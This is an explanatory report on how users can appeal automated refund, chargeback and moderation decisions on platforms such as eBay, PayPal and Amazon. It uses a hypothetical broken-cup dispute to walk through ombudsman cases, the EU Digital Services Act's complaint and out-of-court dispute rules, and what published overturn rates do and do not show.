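# Appealing automated dispute decisions on marketplaces, payment networks and app stores

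## How platforms decide disputes, and how a false input leads to a wrong decision

Online marketplaces, payment services and app stores settle disputes among their users by deciding whether a buyer gets a refund, whether a seller keeps an account, and who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Software does much of this work, mainly because there are so many disputes. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports sales of 1.7 trillion yuan on the large Chinese platforms for the 2025 "Double 11" shopping festival alone, and sales on that scale bring more refund claims than any staff could read closely. An automated decision is a decision on a claim, account or listing that software makes wholly or mostly by itself. An appeal is a request for the same company, or another body, to review the decision.

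Most of these decisions depend on material that one side submits, such as a photo, an invoice, a chat log or a report about another user. If that material is false, the decision can be wrong even if every later step works as designed. A fabricated input is a false photo, document, message or report that someone submits as evidence, whether or not AI made it.

### A cup arrives broken

Suppose a woman sells a cup on eBay for £20. A week later the buyer writes that it arrived broken in two and attaches a photo.

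The buyer has to take the claim to the seller first. If the seller has not resolved it after three business days, the buyer can ask eBay to step in. Nobody at eBay has seen the cup, so the evidence is limited to the buyer's photo and the seller's listing pictures, postage receipt and perhaps a snapshot of the cup before she wrapped it.

eBay normally answers within 48 hours, and may tell the buyer to send the item back. On the Chinese platforms that Zhang and colleagues studied, software often takes this step alone: it approves a refund when the claim meets set criteria, such as a price below a threshold or certain keywords in the buyer's message. One platform worker described claims going through the automated chain "with just two pictures".

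When eBay decides for the buyer, it refunds the full price and recovers the sum from the seller. It does not refund the fee it charged her on the sale, and it may add a defect to her selling record. It notifies both sides. If eBay has not asked the buyer to return the pieces, the seller loses the cup as well as the price and the fee.

She has 30 calendar days to appeal, and she must provide new evidence. eBay's *Appeal the outcome of a case as a seller* gives as examples tracking details that show delivery, proof that a returned item went astray, documents showing that the item matches its listing, and proof that the buyer already had a refund. None of these is much use to her. Tracking shows that the parcel arrived, but not the condition of its contents. Her snapshot shows that the cup was whole when she packed it, but the buyer doesn't dispute that and says it broke on the way. A buyer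 who loses is in a better position, because eBay accepts further photographs of the fault as grounds for a buyer's appeal, and a buyer can always take another photograph or fake one.

She lacks independent evidence, meaning evidence from a source that the party relying on it does not control. The courier's delivery scan is independent, but it does not prove the fact she needs to prove. eBay usually answers the appeal within another 48 hours, and its answer is final. After that she can sue the buyer over £20 or let it go.

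### A refund, a ban and a chargeback

The cup case is a dispute between two users, and the platform decides which of them takes the loss. People often confuse this with enforcement, where the platform acts against one user by removing a listing or closing an account, and with a payment dispute, where the buyer's bank tries to take the payment back from the seller's bank. The same photo of the cup can lead to any of the three, and the seller's rights depend on which one it is.

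In a dispute with another user, a user mostly has the rights that the platform's terms give her. The European Consumer Centre in the Netherlands explains in *Having trouble buying or selling through the Vinted platform?* (2024) that buyer protection on Vinted, a second-hand clothing app, is a service the company sells, that no law regulates it, and that Vinted is free to set its terms and decide disputes under them. The centre cannot compel Vinted to change a decision, and it has not taken Vinted cases since October 2025.

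A British seller, Miss C, faced the same problem in *DRN-6195491*, a 2026 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints about financial firms. eBay had refunded her buyer, and she got back neither the item nor the money. She said eBay told her that she could appeal, though not online, and later that she could not appeal. The ombudsman accepted that she had lost out but rejected her complaint. The ombudsman had power only over eBay's regulated payments company, which had only put a hold on her balance. A separate, unregulated eBay company runs the marketplace and had decided the dispute.

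PayPal also decides claims between buyers and sellers, but it is itself a regulated payment firm, so the ombudsman could examine its refusal to refund a Miss F. The ombudsman upheld her complaint in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3578824*. The two women had similar disputes, but different companies in the chain had made the decisions.

Users have more rights in enforcement cases, at least in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and gives the user ways to complain. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 gives business sellers similar protection, although the EU may repeal it (Göhsl 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*). A dispute between users can also lead to enforcement. For example, eBay may suspend a buyer it catches abusing its refund guarantee.

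Payment disputes follow the card network's rules, and the buyer and seller take part through their banks. The best-known form is the chargeback, which returns a card payment to the buyer at the seller's expense. If a buyer files a chargeback, eBay immediately closes any refund request for the same sale. A seller who has already reimbursed eBay and then loses the chargeback can appeal with proof of that loss.

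Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a person can contest a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, and can demand that a human step in. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue for a broad reading of the article, under which people can also claim the information that the decision-maker used about them and submit further facts. Someone who loses a livelihood to an automated ban has a fair case for invoking Article 22, but losing the price of a cup would probably not count as a significant effect.

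### Misapplied rules, bad rules and false facts

If the seller is right that the refund was a mistake, the error can lie in three places. The platform may have misapplied its rule to true facts, as when the photo shows a faint mark in the glaze that the listing mentioned and the software classes it as a crack. The rule itself may be bad, for instance one that refunds every claim under £25 without asking for the item back. Or the facts may be false, as when the cup is intact and the crack exists only in the picture.

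Freiesleben and colleagues give a notation that keeps these apart. Let *x* be the true facts of a case and *x̃* the facts on file. Let *p(x)* be the true probability, given those true facts, of the thing the decision-maker cares about (here, that the cup broke on the way), *p̂* the software's estimate of that probability, and *τ* the threshold above which the platform pays. By its own standards, the platform should refund if *p(x)* > *τ*. It actually refunds if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*. When *p̂* is a poor estimate of *p*, the platform is, roughly, misapplying its rule. When *x̃* differs from *x*, it is working from false facts, and even a perfect estimate of *p* can still lead to the wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints about the rule itself, such as that *τ* is too low or that the platform is asking the wrong question, because a person who makes one is no longer holding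 the decision-maker to its own principles.

The paper also proves a small theorem about false facts. Assume that the software decides correctly on whatever facts it receives. If a person can prove that the true facts are *x* rather than *x̃*, and the software would have decided differently on *x*, then the decision fails by the platform's own standard and the person has grounds to overturn it. Both conditions matter in the cup case. The seller has to prove the condition of an object that she last saw before she posted it. Proving that the photo is fake is not enough, because a buyer whose cup really did break, and who threw the pieces away, might fake a picture afterwards and would still be owed the refund.

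A second reading of the file will often mend a misapplied rule. The mark in the glaze is there in the photo, and a more careful reviewer will see it for what it is. A second reading does nothing about a bad rule if the reviewer has to apply the same one. With a false photo the trouble is different, and a line of probability shows it:

odds that the cup broke, given the photo = odds before the photo × P(photo | broke) / P(photo | whole)

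A photo of a broken cup supports the buyer's claim only to the extent that the buyer is more likely to submit it if the cup broke than if it didn't. When a convincing fake took skill and an evening's work, such a photo was strong evidence. If a buyer is willing to lie and can generate the photo with one typed instruction, the two likelihoods are almost equal, so the platform is left with what it already believed about buyers' honesty. A second reviewer who looks at the same file gets no new evidence. Only a new observation that would come out differently if the cup were intact can change the odds.

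The usual way to get one is a verification action, a step that checks evidence against another source, such as a call to the supplier named on an invoice. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals by suspended sellers at Amazon, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. Second reviewers often reversed the result because they had made checks that the first reviewer skipped, not because they reasoned better about the same documents. In a set of 27 appeals, the 19 that ended in reversal involved 4.89 investigative steps on average, against 2.00 in the other eight. The sample is small, and a reviewer about to overrule a colleague has good reason to write down every check, so some of the gap may come from more thorough record-keeping. The explanation still fits the arithmetic above. The paper divides a decision into the evidence, the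 action that tests it, the factor (the finding that the test supports) and the outcome. For the cup, the photo is the evidence, "arrived broken" is the factor and the refund is the outcome, but no action tested the photo.

A careful second look sometimes exposes a forgery. A toy merchant told Zhang and colleagues about a photo of a phone case that had snapped neatly down the middle, although plastic does not break that way. But the merchant relied on knowledge from outside the file, and others in the study said they often could no longer tell when a photo was fake.

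### Who pays for the error

A wrongful grant occurs when the decision-maker accepts a false claim, and a wrongful denial occurs when it refuses a true one. If the buyer edited the photo, the refund is a wrongful grant and the seller pays for it. If a seller doctors a delivery record, the platform may turn away a buyer whose parcel never came, which is a wrongful denial that the buyer pays for. Either way, the fabricated input harms the party who did not supply it. That party is usually also less able to prove what happened, since the seller never saw the cup arrive and the buyer has no parcel to photograph.

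Returning the item does not always settle a dispute. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5842713*, a seller, Mr B, got an item back, but the investigator noted that neither eBay company could be sure what he had sent or whether the returned item was the same one.

Platforms can reduce wrongful grants by asking buyers for more proof, but this also leads to more wrongful denials. An honest buyer may have thrown away the broken pieces, or may not want to film themselves opening every parcel. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that buyers mostly decline to provide unboxing videos. Some of these buyers are presumably hiding something and others are just busy, but the platform can't tell which from the refusal alone.

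It is hard to know from outside how often platforms err in either direction. Companies and researchers can most easily report the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, not the share of all decisions that are wrong. People who lose £20 often do not appeal, and a buyer who won with a fake photo never will. The rate also varies with the mix of cases. In the Amazon data, second reviewers reversed 19 of 27 rejections (70 percent) in one batch and 48 of 136 (35 percent) in a later four-week run of the same kind of appeal.

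### What makes an appeal worth having

Contestability is the extent to which a person affected by a decision can learn the reasons for it, respond to them, and get the decision changed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word more narrowly, to mean providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the result. A seller may well be able to get a review without having any chance of overturning the result.

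How far a decision can be contested in practice depends on who may appeal, what they are told, what new evidence the reviewer obtains, and whether anyone carries out the result.

Under the written rules, both sides of the cup dispute may appeal, though Miss C's experience shows that this does not always hold in practice. Deadlines also limit appeals. PayPal gives sellers ten days to appeal after a case closes.

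The person who loses a dispute cannot answer the grounds for the decision if she does not know them. PayPal typically treats its decisions as final unless someone brings new information, and it lists a request for an explanation among the usual reasons for denying an appeal. The seller must therefore guess which new document would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant whom a bank turns down because it has the wrong figure for her debts. Their remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it is right. In a dispute between two people, this works only if the platform shows the record to the person it hurts. Asking the buyer to confirm the photo would achieve nothing, but the seller might notice that the handle is the wrong shape if she could see it.

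eBay and PayPal both leave it to whoever appeals to find new evidence. PayPal's user agreement does, however, let it require a buyer to ship disputed goods back to the seller, to PayPal or to a third party. In Miss F's case, PayPal said it had not had the chance to inspect the goods, and the evidence of rust and damage included her own photographs. Even an outside body that is fully independent of the platform may have only one side's photographs to judge from.

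A platform can easily carry out a decision while it still holds the money. eBay, for example, could refund Miss C's buyer straight from her marketplace balance. Reversing a refund is harder, because by the time an appeal succeeds the buyer has usually had the money for days or weeks. A merchant in the Chinese study said that once the platform has paid the customer and closed the case, "it is very hard to get the money back", even when the returned item proves the claim false.

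## Complaints to the platform under the Digital Services Act

Suppose the woman who sold the cup lives in the EU and makes cups for a living, and the marketplace takes down her listing. A rival has reported her cups as copies of his design and attached a registration certificate that he forged. The Digital Services Act applies because the marketplace acted against her listing rather than deciding a refund dispute. Since February 2024, the Act has given users in her position the right to an explanation and the right to complain to the platform for free.

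### The explanation she gets

Article 17 of the Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), requires a platform to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes something the user posted, cuts off payments, or suspends the service or the account because it considers the posted material illegal or contrary to its terms. The platform must send the statement by the day the restriction starts. The statement must describe the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts the platform relied on, whether someone's notice prompted the decision, and whether software found the material or made the decision. It must also name the law or contract term at issue, explain why the material breaks it, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

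Platforms do not have to notify users when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", roughly spam. A platform that mistakes an honest seller for a spammer may send her no notice, so she has to find out about the action herself.

The statement of reasons has to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that no benchmark or guidance comes with this standard, so each platform sets its own level of detail. Platforms also file their statements in a public Commission database, where they must choose one of seventeen categories. One is a catch-all for other breaches of the platform's terms, and a platform that picks it need not identify the rule. The catch-all includes goods that the platform does not allow, but prohibited products also have their own category, so a marketplace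 could truthfully file the same removed listing under either. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms rarely fill in the optional field that links to the rule. The message to the user may be fuller than the database entry, but a user who gets too little detail may have to go to court for more. One user of X brought a small claim in Amsterdam to obtain a statement of the reason, scope and duration of a restriction, according to the judgment that Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024) published in English.

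### The complaint

Under Article 20 she can complain to the platform itself, online and free of charge, for at least six months after it told her of its decision. She doesn't have to cite any law, because the recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, rule out such formal requirements. Her rival could have used the same system to complain if the marketplace had read his report and left the cups on sale.

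The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to consider the listing lawful and within the terms, or information showing that the seller's conduct does not warrant the measure. The duty depends on what the seller puts in the complaint, and Article 20 does not require the platform to look for more. The platform may not decide the complaint by software alone, and it must send the seller a reasoned answer that mentions the independent dispute bodies provided for in Article 21.

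Article 19 exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets from the complaint system and from the rules on dispute bodies and misuse. A firm that outgrows these limits keeps the exemption for another year, unless it counts as a very large platform. Article 17 still applies to small firms, so a seller on a small craft marketplace would get reasons for a removal, but the Act would give her no right to complain to the platform about them.

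The big marketplaces have no such way out. *GC*, eucrim's note on the judgment, reports that in November 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's designation of Amazon's store as a very large platform. The court rejected Amazon's objection that its store enables the sale of goods and does not spread information or opinions. Even so, Article 20 applies to a marketplace mainly through the information that sellers post there, such as listings.

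### Why a refund ruling probably falls outside

If the marketplace had refunded a buyer at her expense instead, Article 20 would probably not help her. The article covers a platform's decisions on notices of illegal content. It also covers decisions to restrict the visibility of a user's information, her access to the service, her account, or her ability to earn money from the information, if the reason is that the information is illegal or breaks the terms. A decision that a cup arrived broken is not about whether anything she posted was legal. Taking back the price doesn't match any of the listed restrictions either. The closest is the restriction on earning money from information, but the recitals explain it with advertising revenue.

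The Act defines illegal content very broadly, including information that breaks the law in relation to an activity such as the sale of products. A listing that passes off a chipped cup as undamaged could qualify, and a buyer could report it, but a successful report would remove the listing without refunding the buyer. The seller might try to report the buyer's fake photo, but a photo in a private dispute file probably does not count as content on the service. Even if it did, the report would only get the photo deleted.

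The rest of the Act supports the narrow reading. Article 30(4) expressly lets traders complain when a marketplace refuses or suspends them over their identity details, so the legislators could have extended the right to refunds as well, but did not. For consumers' disputes with businesses over purchases, recital 60 refers to Directive 2013/11 on alternative dispute resolution (ADR), in which recognised bodies settle disputes outside court.

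Regulators describe the scope in similar terms in their guidance on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which review the same decisions that users can complain about under Article 20. *Out of Court Dispute Settlement Bodies* (2024), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, refers readers to Article 20 as well. The Romanian regulator ANCOM lists restrictions on content and accounts, rejected reports, and the removal of traders over identity checks. *Have you faced issues on Online Platforms?*, from the Latvian consumer authority PTAC, includes shopping platforms but refers to content moderation decisions. None of them mentions refunds, and no court appears to have ruled on whether refund decisions are covered.

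The European Commission's *Quality requirements for dispute resolution procedures offered by online marketplaces* (2023) notes that the ADR directive does not regulate marketplaces' own refund procedures, and that their fairness "can therefore not be ascertained". It recommends that marketplaces show each party the other's evidence and let them comment on it, give written grounds, disclose when software decides, and let either party ask for a review by a person. Each of these measures would have been useful to the cup seller in the refund dispute, but the recommendation is not binding and covers only disputes between a consumer and a trader, so it would not apply to her private sale. Under Directive 2025/2647, a party can ask for a person to review the outcome when an ADR body uses automated means, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, but this right does not extend to a marketplace's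 own claims desk.

eBay also offers mediation to business sellers based in the EU over any action it takes that affects them, such as removing listings, suspending accounts or restricting selling (*Mediation and out-of-court dispute settlement*).

If the marketplace catches the buyer with a fake photo and closes his account for breaking its terms, he can probably complain under Article 20, and the marketplace may not reject his complaint using software alone. Oddly, the seller whose money paid for the refund has no such right.

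### The forged certificate

To get her listing removed, the rival had to submit a notice with an explanation, a link to the listing, his name and email address, and a statement that he believed in good faith that the notice was accurate. The Act does not require proof, but the certificate he added was useful. A platform is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but a notice counts as knowledge if a diligent platform could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A certificate that looks genuine makes the illegality seem plain. Once the platform has that knowledge, it must act quickly to keep its protection from liability. A marketplace that wrongly keeps the listing up risks a lawsuit, while one that wrongly removes it owes the seller a statement of reasons and perhaps an answer to a complaint, so wrongful removal is less risky for the marketplace.

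How much she learns depends on the accusation. The statement must disclose that a notice prompted the removal, but it names the sender only where strictly necessary, for which the recitals give intellectual property as the example. Here she would probably learn her rival's name and could look up the design in a public register. If he had reported that her glaze contained lead, she would probably not learn who reported it, and she might need to pay for a laboratory test. Article 17 does not oblige the platform to send her the notice or its attachments in either case.

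She could learn even less if a rival used the platform's ordinary report button, which is for breaches of its own terms. The duty to disclose a notice refers to notices of illegal content, so her statement might not mention the rival's report, only the rule she had supposedly broken. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), a test of five social networks by a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, found that users often see the reporting route for the terms first and the legal route at the end of a long list.

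With an extract from the design register, the seller has independent evidence, and the platform must reverse its decision. Without one, the reviewer has only a certificate and her denial. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, which arguably includes a check as simple as looking up the certificate number, but Article 20 doesn't spell this out. By contrast, Article 30 requires marketplaces to make best efforts to check a trader's identity details, either against official databases or by asking for documents from reliable sources. The Act has no equivalent requirement for documents that someone else submits against a seller.

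Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to stop processing notices and complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform has to weigh their number, their share of everything the person has submitted, the gravity of the misuse and, where it can tell, the person's intention. But recital 63 treats a notice as manifestly unfounded only when that is evident to a layperson "without any substantive analysis". A competent forgery does not meet this test because it is made to look genuine to a layperson, and a rival who sends only one is not submitting them frequently. The recitals leave open a claim for damages against him under national law, but the person he targeted could pursue it only if she knew who he was.

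The Act has a stricter system for trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices platforms must treat with priority. If a platform has information, including from handling complaints, that a trusted flagger has sent many inaccurate notices, it must pass this to the regulator, which can suspend the flagger's status while it investigates. Platforms have no comparable duty to report a competitor that uses a forged certificate. Outsiders have had little idea how often false notices occur, and Tessa and colleagues note that transparency reports often left out how platforms deal with misuse of their reporting tools.

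Platforms try to deter false reports. HateAid found that YouTube asks for a full name and a declaration under penalty of perjury, and that TikTok's form warns of legal consequences and limits the explanation to 400 characters. HateAid objects that this deters people who have been threatened or insulted and do not want to give their names, and it wants anonymous reporting. Sellers have the opposite interest, because they first need a name to show that a notice is malicious. Under the Act, a notice should include a name and an email address, except when it concerns child sexual abuse material, but platforms do not have to check that the name is real.

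### What the 30 percent measures

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users across the whole system appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so a seller who complains is nearly always arguing about terms the platform wrote.

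The 30 percent is an overturn rate, so it depends on which decisions people choose to appeal:

odds that an appealed decision is wrong = odds that any decision is wrong × P(appeal | wrong) / P(appeal | right)

Even if reviewers never err, so that 30 percent of appealed decisions were wrong, the Commission's totals are compatible with very different error rates across all decisions, depending on who appeals. If wrongly treated users are twenty times as likely to appeal as correctly treated ones, only 2.1 percent of all decisions are wrong. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the figure is 30 percent. If wrongly treated users are half as likely to appeal, perhaps because spammers appeal everything while ordinary sellers just post their listings again, it is 46 percent.

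Reviewers make mistakes. If they caught only half of the wrong decisions that reached them and never reversed a correct one, 60 percent of the appealed decisions were wrong. False notices add to this problem, because a decision based on a forged notice is counted as correct if it survives the appeal.

Most decisions never reach a reviewer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements of reasons that eight social networks filed in the second half of 2025. At that pace they would file about 2.5 billion in two years, and the Commission's total of 50 million reversals would be 2 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the networks filed patchily and the Commission's total also covers other platforms. On Pinterest, the median time between a user posting something and the platform acting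 on it was 372 days, and many people will not notice the loss of a picture they pinned a year ago.

Platforms also publish the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of flagged items that really do break the rules, which comes closer to an error rate. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, precision ranged from 86 percent for user content on YouTube to 99.8 percent on X, with Facebook at 96 percent. That would mean between 0.2 and 14 mistakes in every hundred interventions, well below 30. But the companies calculate these figures themselves, and some of their other numbers are hard to believe. YouTube reported that its software catches 0.15 percent of the user content that breaks its rules and 99.96 percent of the advertisements that do. Snapchat filed 1.76 million actions on legal notices in the public database but reported 2,961 in its own report for the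 same six months.

Trujillo and colleagues studied only social networks. Article 15 requires marketplaces such as Amazon, Temu, Shein and AliExpress to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, but the Commission's announcement does not break its total down by platform, so it doesn't show whether sellers' complaints succeed more or less often than those of people who post videos.

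Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 items that its lawyers had judged very likely illegal. It filed 134 internal complaints, mostly after platforms had refused to remove the items. The platforms granted 24 percent of these complaints in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. If the lawyers were right, nearly every refusal was wrong, and the platforms corrected few of them.

| Platform | Complaints granted, 2024 | Complaints granted, 2025 |
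|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 33% | 0% |
| TikTok | 19% | 0% |
| X | 18% | 21% |

HateAid does not describe its sample as representative, and because the 134 complaints are spread over two years and several platforms, a few cases can change a rate considerably. It links the fall at Facebook and Instagram to Meta's looser content rules of January 2025, which should not have affected illegal material. YouTube offered no way to complain about its decisions on reported comments.

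The two sets of figures can both be right because they cover different complaints. The Commission's announcement is about users getting back content or accounts that a platform had restricted, while HateAid's figures are about people who want a platform to remove what someone else posted. A platform can reverse its own removals fairly readily and still seldom reverse a decision to leave something up. A seller who complains that a platform refuses to remove a rival's counterfeit of her cup is in the same position as HateAid's complainants.

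### How much of the review a person does

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The first decision on a report, however, may be fully automated if the platform discloses this. BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content* describes a Latvian test of 21 reports in which TikTok and Facebook sent automated messages saying they had found no violation. The automation was lawful, though the moderation may have been bad.

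The article does not specify how long a person must spend on a complaint or what they must look at. An employee might study each complaint afresh, or might confirm the software's proposal with a click. The word "supervision" leaves room for the second practice, though "not solely" should at least rule out a system whose staff only check samples afterwards. Recital 58 refers to "human review where automated means are used", which tends to support the first practice.

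The evidence on whether people or software decide complaints is indirect. HateAid found that TikTok decided 76 percent of its complaints in 2024 after exactly 30 minutes. X decided 88 percent within an hour, while stating that people oversee all complaints. HateAid takes the regular intervals at TikTok as a strong sign of automation. But TikTok could also be collecting human moderators' decisions and sending them out every half hour, which would explain why other answers arrived after 1.5 or 31.5 hours. Speed is also weak evidence, since a moderator can read an insulting comment in seconds. A decision within an hour would be more suspicious for the cup listing, where somebody has to compare a certificate with a register.

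Trujillo and colleagues found that X labelled nearly all its database entries as free of automation although it had acted almost instantly, and that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their transparency reports but not one fully automated decision in the database. These entries concern first decisions, but if their labels are unreliable, a platform's assurance that a person looked at a complaint also deserves some caution. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a 2026 written question to the Commission, Member of the European Parliament Arimont cited HateAid's fall from 24 to 7.2 percent and asked how the Commission reviews and enforces the ban on purely automated answers to complaints.

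## Independent dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

If the marketplace rejects the cup seller's complaint and keeps her listing down, she can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. As with an internal complaint, she can probably dispute the listing's removal but not a refund. The review costs her little or nothing, but the marketplace does not have to follow the body's decision.

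### How Article 21 works

A dispute body needs a certificate from the Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the Act in the body's country. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions. The body must be independent of platforms and users, have expertise in some area of illegal content or platforms' terms, and not tie its members' pay to who wins. A certificate lasts up to five years and is valid in all 27 member states, but the authority can limit it to certain subjects, platforms or languages, and can revoke it. The user chooses the body, so a seller in Lisbon can go to one in Vienna if it handles her kind of dispute and she can write in its language.

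The platform pays the fees if the user wins. In practice it usually pays when the user loses as well, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025), a law firm's guide for platforms. A losing user does not owe the platform its costs unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. The body may charge no more than the procedure costs it, but it could still be tempted to favour users, because they choose where to go and each case brings in a fee. The rule on members' pay removes some of that temptation, but the body still has an interest in attracting cases.

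A dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in highly complex cases. The platform must engage with it in good faith, unless a dispute body has already ruled on the same case. Freshfields notes that what good faith requires is still largely unclear. The decision binds neither side, and the user can still go to court.

### Which bodies take marketplace and app store disputes

The Commission lists nine bodies, the same number that *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) gave in June 2026. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, one of the nine. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had four more applications pending that month (*Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator*, 2026).

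| Body | Country | Covers | Marketplaces or app stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADROIT | Malta | Shopping, booking, trading, gaming, finance and content platforms | Yes, names marketplaces |
| RTR | Austria | Twelve subjects, including fraud and intellectual property, in German | Yes, both |
| Online Platform Dispute Resolution Board (OPVT) | Hungary | All types of dispute, in Hungarian | Yes |
| ADR Center | Italy | Illegal products and content, scams, intellectual property | Subjects fit |
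| ADR Point | Greece | Illegal products and content, scams, intellectual property | Subjects fit |
| Central European Appeals Hub | Slovakia | Illegal content and breaches of platforms' terms | Subjects fit |
| Platform Control | Germany | YouTube, Google Maps, Reddit, dating apps | From May 2026, when it was due to add all very large platforms |
| User Rights | Germany | Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest | No |
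| Appeals Centre Europe | Ireland | Terms of six social networks | No |

So the cup seller has a fair choice on paper, but few sellers have used it. The dispute body hosted by RTR, Austria's media and telecoms regulator, had 922 disputes within its remit in 2025, according to its annual report, RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). Of these, 14 concerned Amazon, 17 the second-hand and classified sites willhaben, Vinted and Kleinanzeigen, 4 eBay and 3 Apple's App Store, a total of 38, or about 4 percent. Some others concerned Google Play, often over copyright, but RTR counts those under Google. Hungary's body received 86 requests in 2025, including one each about eBay, Vinted and Temu, according to NMHH's *Annual Activity Report of the Hungarian Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). The Temu request was about tax, which is outside the body's powers.

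ADROIT is the only body whose entry names marketplaces, but its record is discouraging. Between October 2024 and July 2025, HateAid tested the system by bringing 50 cases about hateful posts, not listings, to four bodies. ADROIT decided none of its eleven cases, several of which had been waiting for more than ten months, and RTR decided one of fourteen. The Malta Communications Authority's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) confirms that ADROIT was still Malta's only certified body at the end of 2025 but gives no caseload, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever decided a marketplace dispute.

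### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

Most of the published evidence on Article 21 comes from the two bodies that handle only social media. The larger, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, gives its figures in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

When a dispute falls within its scope, the centre asks the platform for the disputed post and checks whether the platform applied its own policies correctly, with some regard to human rights. If the platform has not sent the post within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. If the user is complaining about a post that is still online, the centre can follow the link and review it without the platform's help. A deleted post leaves no public copy, and although the user might have a screenshot, only the platform could confirm that nobody had altered it.

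The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the twelve months. About 12,400 were eligible, and by the end of March 2026 it had issued 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It overturned the platform's decision after review in 1,714 cases, upheld it in 1,193, and ruled by default in 7,378.

| Dispute about | Default decisions | Reviewed decisions | Platform overturned, among reviewed |
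|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left online | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| All | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

The centre does not publish the default figure for suspensions. The 5,000 is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total.

The centre's headline figure of 59 percent is the share of reviewed cases in which it disagreed with the platform (1,714 of 2,907). Users won 9,092 rulings in total, but 7,378 of these (81 percent) were defaults, in which the centre did not assess whether the platform was right.

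A default would still be informative if platforms tended to withhold posts when they knew they had made a mistake. The arithmetic is the same as for the photo of the cup:

odds that the platform was wrong, given a default = odds before × P(default | wrong) / P(default | right)

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Because the content was missing in about 98 percent of these cases, it must have been missing nearly as often when the platform was right as when it was wrong. A default is therefore almost no evidence of whether the suspension was justified.

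Users asked the centre to review more than 14,000 suspensions. It was able to examine about one in a hundred of them, and in those it usually sided with the platform. If the reviewed accounts were typical, around 3,000 of the users who won by default would have lost on a proper review. They may not be typical, because a platform can presumably find the offending post more easily when the offence is plain. Still, some spammers and fraudsters must be among those who won by default. Their wins are wrongful in a sense, but harmless as long as the platform ignores them. A default decision does little for someone who lost an account unjustly for the same reason, since the platform can ignore that decision too.

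The 59 percent also depends on who brings cases. About half of the reviewed decisions concerned posts that a platform had left up after somebody reported them as hate speech. Three campaigning organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and presumably chose them carefully. The cases closest to the cup seller's are those in which a platform took down a user's post under its rules on restricted goods and services. The centre overturned 65 of 100 such removals. When a user instead wanted a post taken down for breaking those rules, the platform won all 19 cases.

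### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

User Rights, in Berlin, systematically asks platforms what they did after each ruling, so its figures on compliance are better. They appear in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), an article by two of its staff and three people from Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. The article reports that User Rights received 8,749 cases and found 4,281 inadmissible. Both bodies therefore turn away roughly half of the cases they receive. User Rights considered about half of its inadmissible cases to be outside Article 21 altogether.

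User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. That figure has the same weakness as Appeals Centre Europe's, because it includes cases decided on missing information. These made up 66 percent of decisions where User Rights needed the platform to supply restricted content, and nearly all of them went to the user. In cases it examined on the law, User Rights disagreed with the platform 72.1 percent of the time.

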